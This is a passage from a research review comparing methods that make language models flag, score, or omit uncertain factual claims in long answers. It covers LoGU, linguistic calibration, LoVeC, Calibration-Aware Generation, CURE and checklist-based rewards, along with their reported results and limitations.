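The trained model learned this habit. In one published example, the original model named the wrong parents for Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's fantasy books, while the trained model wrote that their identity "remains uncertain". Martin did name them, so a reader could now wrongly believe that the books leave the question open. The trained model's answer also gives Aegon's birth year as 27 BC and then adds that the model is unsure when he was born, so the reader can't tell whether to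 trust the date.

Another of the researchers' examples flags as uncertain the claim that the actress Marianne McAndrew appeared in "Law & Order: Special Victims Unit: The Movie". No such film seems to exist, so leaving the claim out would have been better than flagging it.

### Stating how sure the model is

A plain "I am not sure" leaves out the model's best guess. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that a model should give its guess along with its confidence, because a reader making a decision can use both.

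Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first stage, Llama wrote several paragraphs in response to each request, another language model merged them into one, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs. If a claim appeared in nine of ten paragraphs, the merged paragraph would state it with about 90% confidence.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. A program standing in for a reader read each new paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was

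$$\text{reward} = \log(\text{probability the reader gives to the correct answer}).$$

Suppose the correct birth year is 1871. If a paragraph leads the reader to give 1868 a 40% chance and 1871 a 30% chance, the reward is log 0.3, or about −1.2. A bare "I don't know" that leaves the reader with forty equally likely years gets about −3.7. Stating 1868 with complete confidence gets a far lower reward, because the reader then gives 1871 almost no chance. This reward therefore favors a guess with an honest probability over a bare "I don't know".

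Band and colleagues also tested the paragraphs on people, who read each one and gave probabilities for the answers to a trivia question. Some paragraphs came from the model that stated its confidence, and others from a version of the same model trained only for accuracy. People chose the right answer about equally often with both, 60.1% and 59.6% of the time, but the calibration error in their probabilities was 0.116 with the model that stated its confidence and 0.404 with the accuracy-trained one.

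The figure of 0.404 equals the share of answers that readers of the plain paragraphs got wrong, which implies they were almost completely certain of every answer, right or wrong. The researchers had told them to ignore what they knew and rely on the text, so ordinary readers may be more skeptical. The test shows that people can use stated confidence when asked to, but not how much attention they pay to it in everyday reading. The researchers also asked about one fact per paragraph, usually the main one.

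Biographies were harder, with a calibration error of 0.266 across 500 people, compared with 0.601 for the accuracy-trained model. The share of true claims rose from 39.9% to 46.8%, which the researchers attribute partly to less precise claims. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne was born in South Africa, so both countries it suggested to the reader were wrong, despite the hedge.

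*LoVeC* adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each sentence without changing the prose. The researchers chose numbers because a program can read them easily, whereas Yang and colleagues preferred words because they are closer to normal conversation. *LoVeC*'s training reward penalizes confident errors most heavily.

In Llama-3-8B's biographies, the average squared gap between the trained model's confidence scores and the sentences' accuracy was 9% to 10%, compared with 20% for a leading method that compares repeated answers. The trained model's advantage in ranking the sentences was much smaller. Its rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.67 to 0.69, compared with 0.64 for repeated answers, where 1 is a perfect match. It was also 20 times faster, because it wrote each text only once.

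A single score for a sentence doesn't show which of its claims is doubtful. "She was born in Bergen in 1868 and studied in Paris" might get a 7 because two of its three claims are right, and the reader couldn't tell that the year was wrong. LoVeC also kept the answers about as long and as accurate as before, so false sentences remain in them. The method helps only if the reader notices the low scores or a program filters out those sentences.

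### Building the answer from reliable claims

*Only Say What You Know* describes Calibration-Aware Generation, a method meant to let a reasoning model consider uncertain facts in its reasoning but keep them out of its answer.

To create training examples, the researchers had a model answer 5,000 questions from a Reddit-based collection. They checked the claims in each reasoning step with VeriScore and labeled the step reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer using only facts from the reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, so about a fifth of the claims in those training examples were still unsupported.

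The researchers fine-tuned models on these examples, which taught them to label their own reasoning and answer accordingly. They then had smaller models learn from larger ones in a second stage of training. These are the results for Qwen3-4B after both stages, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Qwen3-4B | Overall score, five tests | Biographies: true share | Biographies: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
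| Before training | 60.6 | 26.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained to answer or decline | 37.9 | 18.4 | 34.0 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 66.1 | 33.5 | 55.2 |

The overall score comes from VeriScore, which gives a declined request zero for both accuracy and completeness. This explains why the version trained to answer or decline did so badly, and its 18.4% doesn't mean it wrote more falsehoods.

Calibration-Aware Generation made biographies more accurate, but about two thirds of their claims were still false. Leaving out the claims that a small model rates as uncertain can't produce a reliable biography if the model doesn't rate most of its errors as uncertain.

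*Only Say What You Know* reports that the final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but completeness fell only slightly on average. Most of the removed text may have been filler. The cap on the completeness score may also hide some losses, since an answer well above the cap can lose true claims without losing points.

The method worked best when the threshold for calling a step reliable was about 0.4 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 is right for someone to whom a false claim does only two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. That might suit a casual reader, but a doctor or lawyer would probably want a higher threshold and a shorter answer.

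The labels affect what the model writes. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The model has therefore already labeled the uncertain claims by the time it writes the answer, but the reader doesn't see the labels.

Whether an answer flags or omits an uncertain claim therefore depends largely on how those marks are used. The researchers told GPT-5 to "downweight, soften, or omit" unreliable information, so some training answers may contain softened claims rather than leave them out. A different instruction could have produced explicit flags from the same marks. Comparing the two approaches would test the remedies fairly, because the model's knowledge and the marks would be the same in both.

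### Combining scores with omissions

The CURE method in Liu and Wang's *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) both omits and flags uncertain claims. The model reasons about the request and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program drops the claims below a chosen threshold, and the model writes the answer from the rest, with the confidence printed next to each claim.

CURE raised the share of true claims in Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, which favors many true claims, reached 47.1% on biographies and 79.4% on LongFact.

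Most of the improvement in biographies came from the stage that taught confidence. In that stage, the researchers trained the model on pairs of outputs that contained the same claims but different confidence scores. Surprisingly, this raised the accuracy of the claims themselves from 49.2% to 64.7%. Liu and Wang take this as a sign that learning to judge its claims helps a model write better ones.

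CURE's confidence scores were less impressive in biographies. Their calibration error was 0.189, worse than the 0.124 for the original model's word probabilities. The trained model was also no better at separating true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.676 compared with 0.691. A reader would see fewer false claims but could not rely heavily on the confidence scores beside the claims.

Liu and Wang also found that training for accuracy and confidence together works badly. As the model improves, most of its claims become true, so it can score well by being confident about everything. In their experiment, about 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9. They therefore trained confidence separately and kept the later accuracy training from changing the scores.

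CURE lets the user choose the threshold without retraining the model. A higher threshold gives a shorter, more accurate answer, and a lower one covers more. But the user sees scores only for the claims that stay in the answer. The painter's biography might show 0.8 next to Paris and leave out her teacher, whose name got the lowest score.

### Deciding what an answer must contain

Omissions are hard to judge unless someone specifies what the answer should cover. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues gave each request a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each drafted a checklist, and another model merged the two. Optional points count only after the answer has covered all the required ones.

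They trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards based on these checklists and on whether the answer contained any unsupported claim. The results are averages over four tests, some of which give the model a text to work from:

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Answers with every claim supported (%) | Checklist score (%) | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 |
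| Checklist only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and overall preference | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but those answers covered fewer of the important points. Rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effect. The mixed reward, which gave half its weight to support, improved both measures over the original model.

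An answer counts as supported only if every claim in it is supported. This favors short answers, so the mixed reward's lower score could come largely from its longer answers. Wang and colleagues note that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the share of fully supported answers.

No reward fixed the biographies written from memory, which the researchers put down to gaps in what the model knows about the people.

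A checklist could also reward flags, though none of these rewards gives separate credit for one. Suppose an answer earns 1 for getting a required point right, −1 for getting it wrong, 0.2 for flagging it as unknown and 0 for leaving it out. A model with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average by stating the point, so it should state it when *p* is above 60% and flag it otherwise. It would never gain by skipping a required point. Flags on details outside the checklist would earn nothing. In the painter example, the checklist would probably include the birth year but not the Salon exhibition.

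### What readers make of flags and gaps

Yang and colleagues asked three people with computer science degrees to rate Mistral-7B's answers to 100 requests. The most helpful answers came from the version of LoGU that aimed for hedges on 20% of claims. Raising the target to 60% made the answers noticeably less helpful and less fluent. The raters also said hedges could help draw attention to important gaps, such as not knowing a person's birth date.

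However, unlike ordinary readers, the raters saw highlighting that showed which claims were correct, incorrect or uncertain. The rating guide also told them that uncertainty is generally better than incorrect information on critical points, so their scores partly reflect that instruction. The test is better evidence about how the number of hedges affects usefulness, since raters found the answers with many hedges less useful even when they could see which claims were false.

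The study also didn't compare flagging uncertain claims with omitting them. Its unhedged answers were the model's originals, with all their false claims. A fairer comparison would have used the same answers with the hedges removed.

Flagging some claims may also lead readers to trust the others too much. After LoGU training, Mistral-7B's average biography contained 6.3 hedges and 6.5 unhedged false claims. About a third of the unhedged claims were false, but a reader might assume they were reliable because other claims were flagged. An answer that omits uncertain claims can contain just as many false claims, but it doesn't give the impression that the doubtful ones have been marked.

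Leaving out an uncertain claim can mislead readers by making an answer look complete. If someone asks which drugs interact with a medicine and the model omits the one it is unsure about, the reader may assume that drug is safe to combine with the medicine. Flagging the uncertain drug is clearly better, even if the flag makes the list longer and turns out to be unnecessary. The same applies to any fact the user specifically asked for, since the user would otherwise have to guess whether the model overlooked the request.

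For an ordinary biography, the model could leave out doubtful claims and add one sentence at the end, such as "I have left out her birth year and the name of her teacher because I was not sure of them." This would keep the text readable and show the reader what to look up. A method like Calibration-Aware Generation already produces the labels needed for this note. The note would still not cover errors that the model doesn't doubt, and its wording should make clear that the model is unsure, not that the facts are unknown.

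An experiment could test these judgments by giving people the painter's biography with flags, with omissions or with a note at the end. Every version would include the same unflagged false claim, such as the wrong city for her studies. Readers would then say when the painter was born, where she studied, how sure they were and what they would check before using the text. If readers trusted the false city more in the flagged version, the flags would be making the rest of the biography seem more reliable than it is. If readers of the version with omissions rarely thought to check the birth year, that would be a strong reason to mention the gap.
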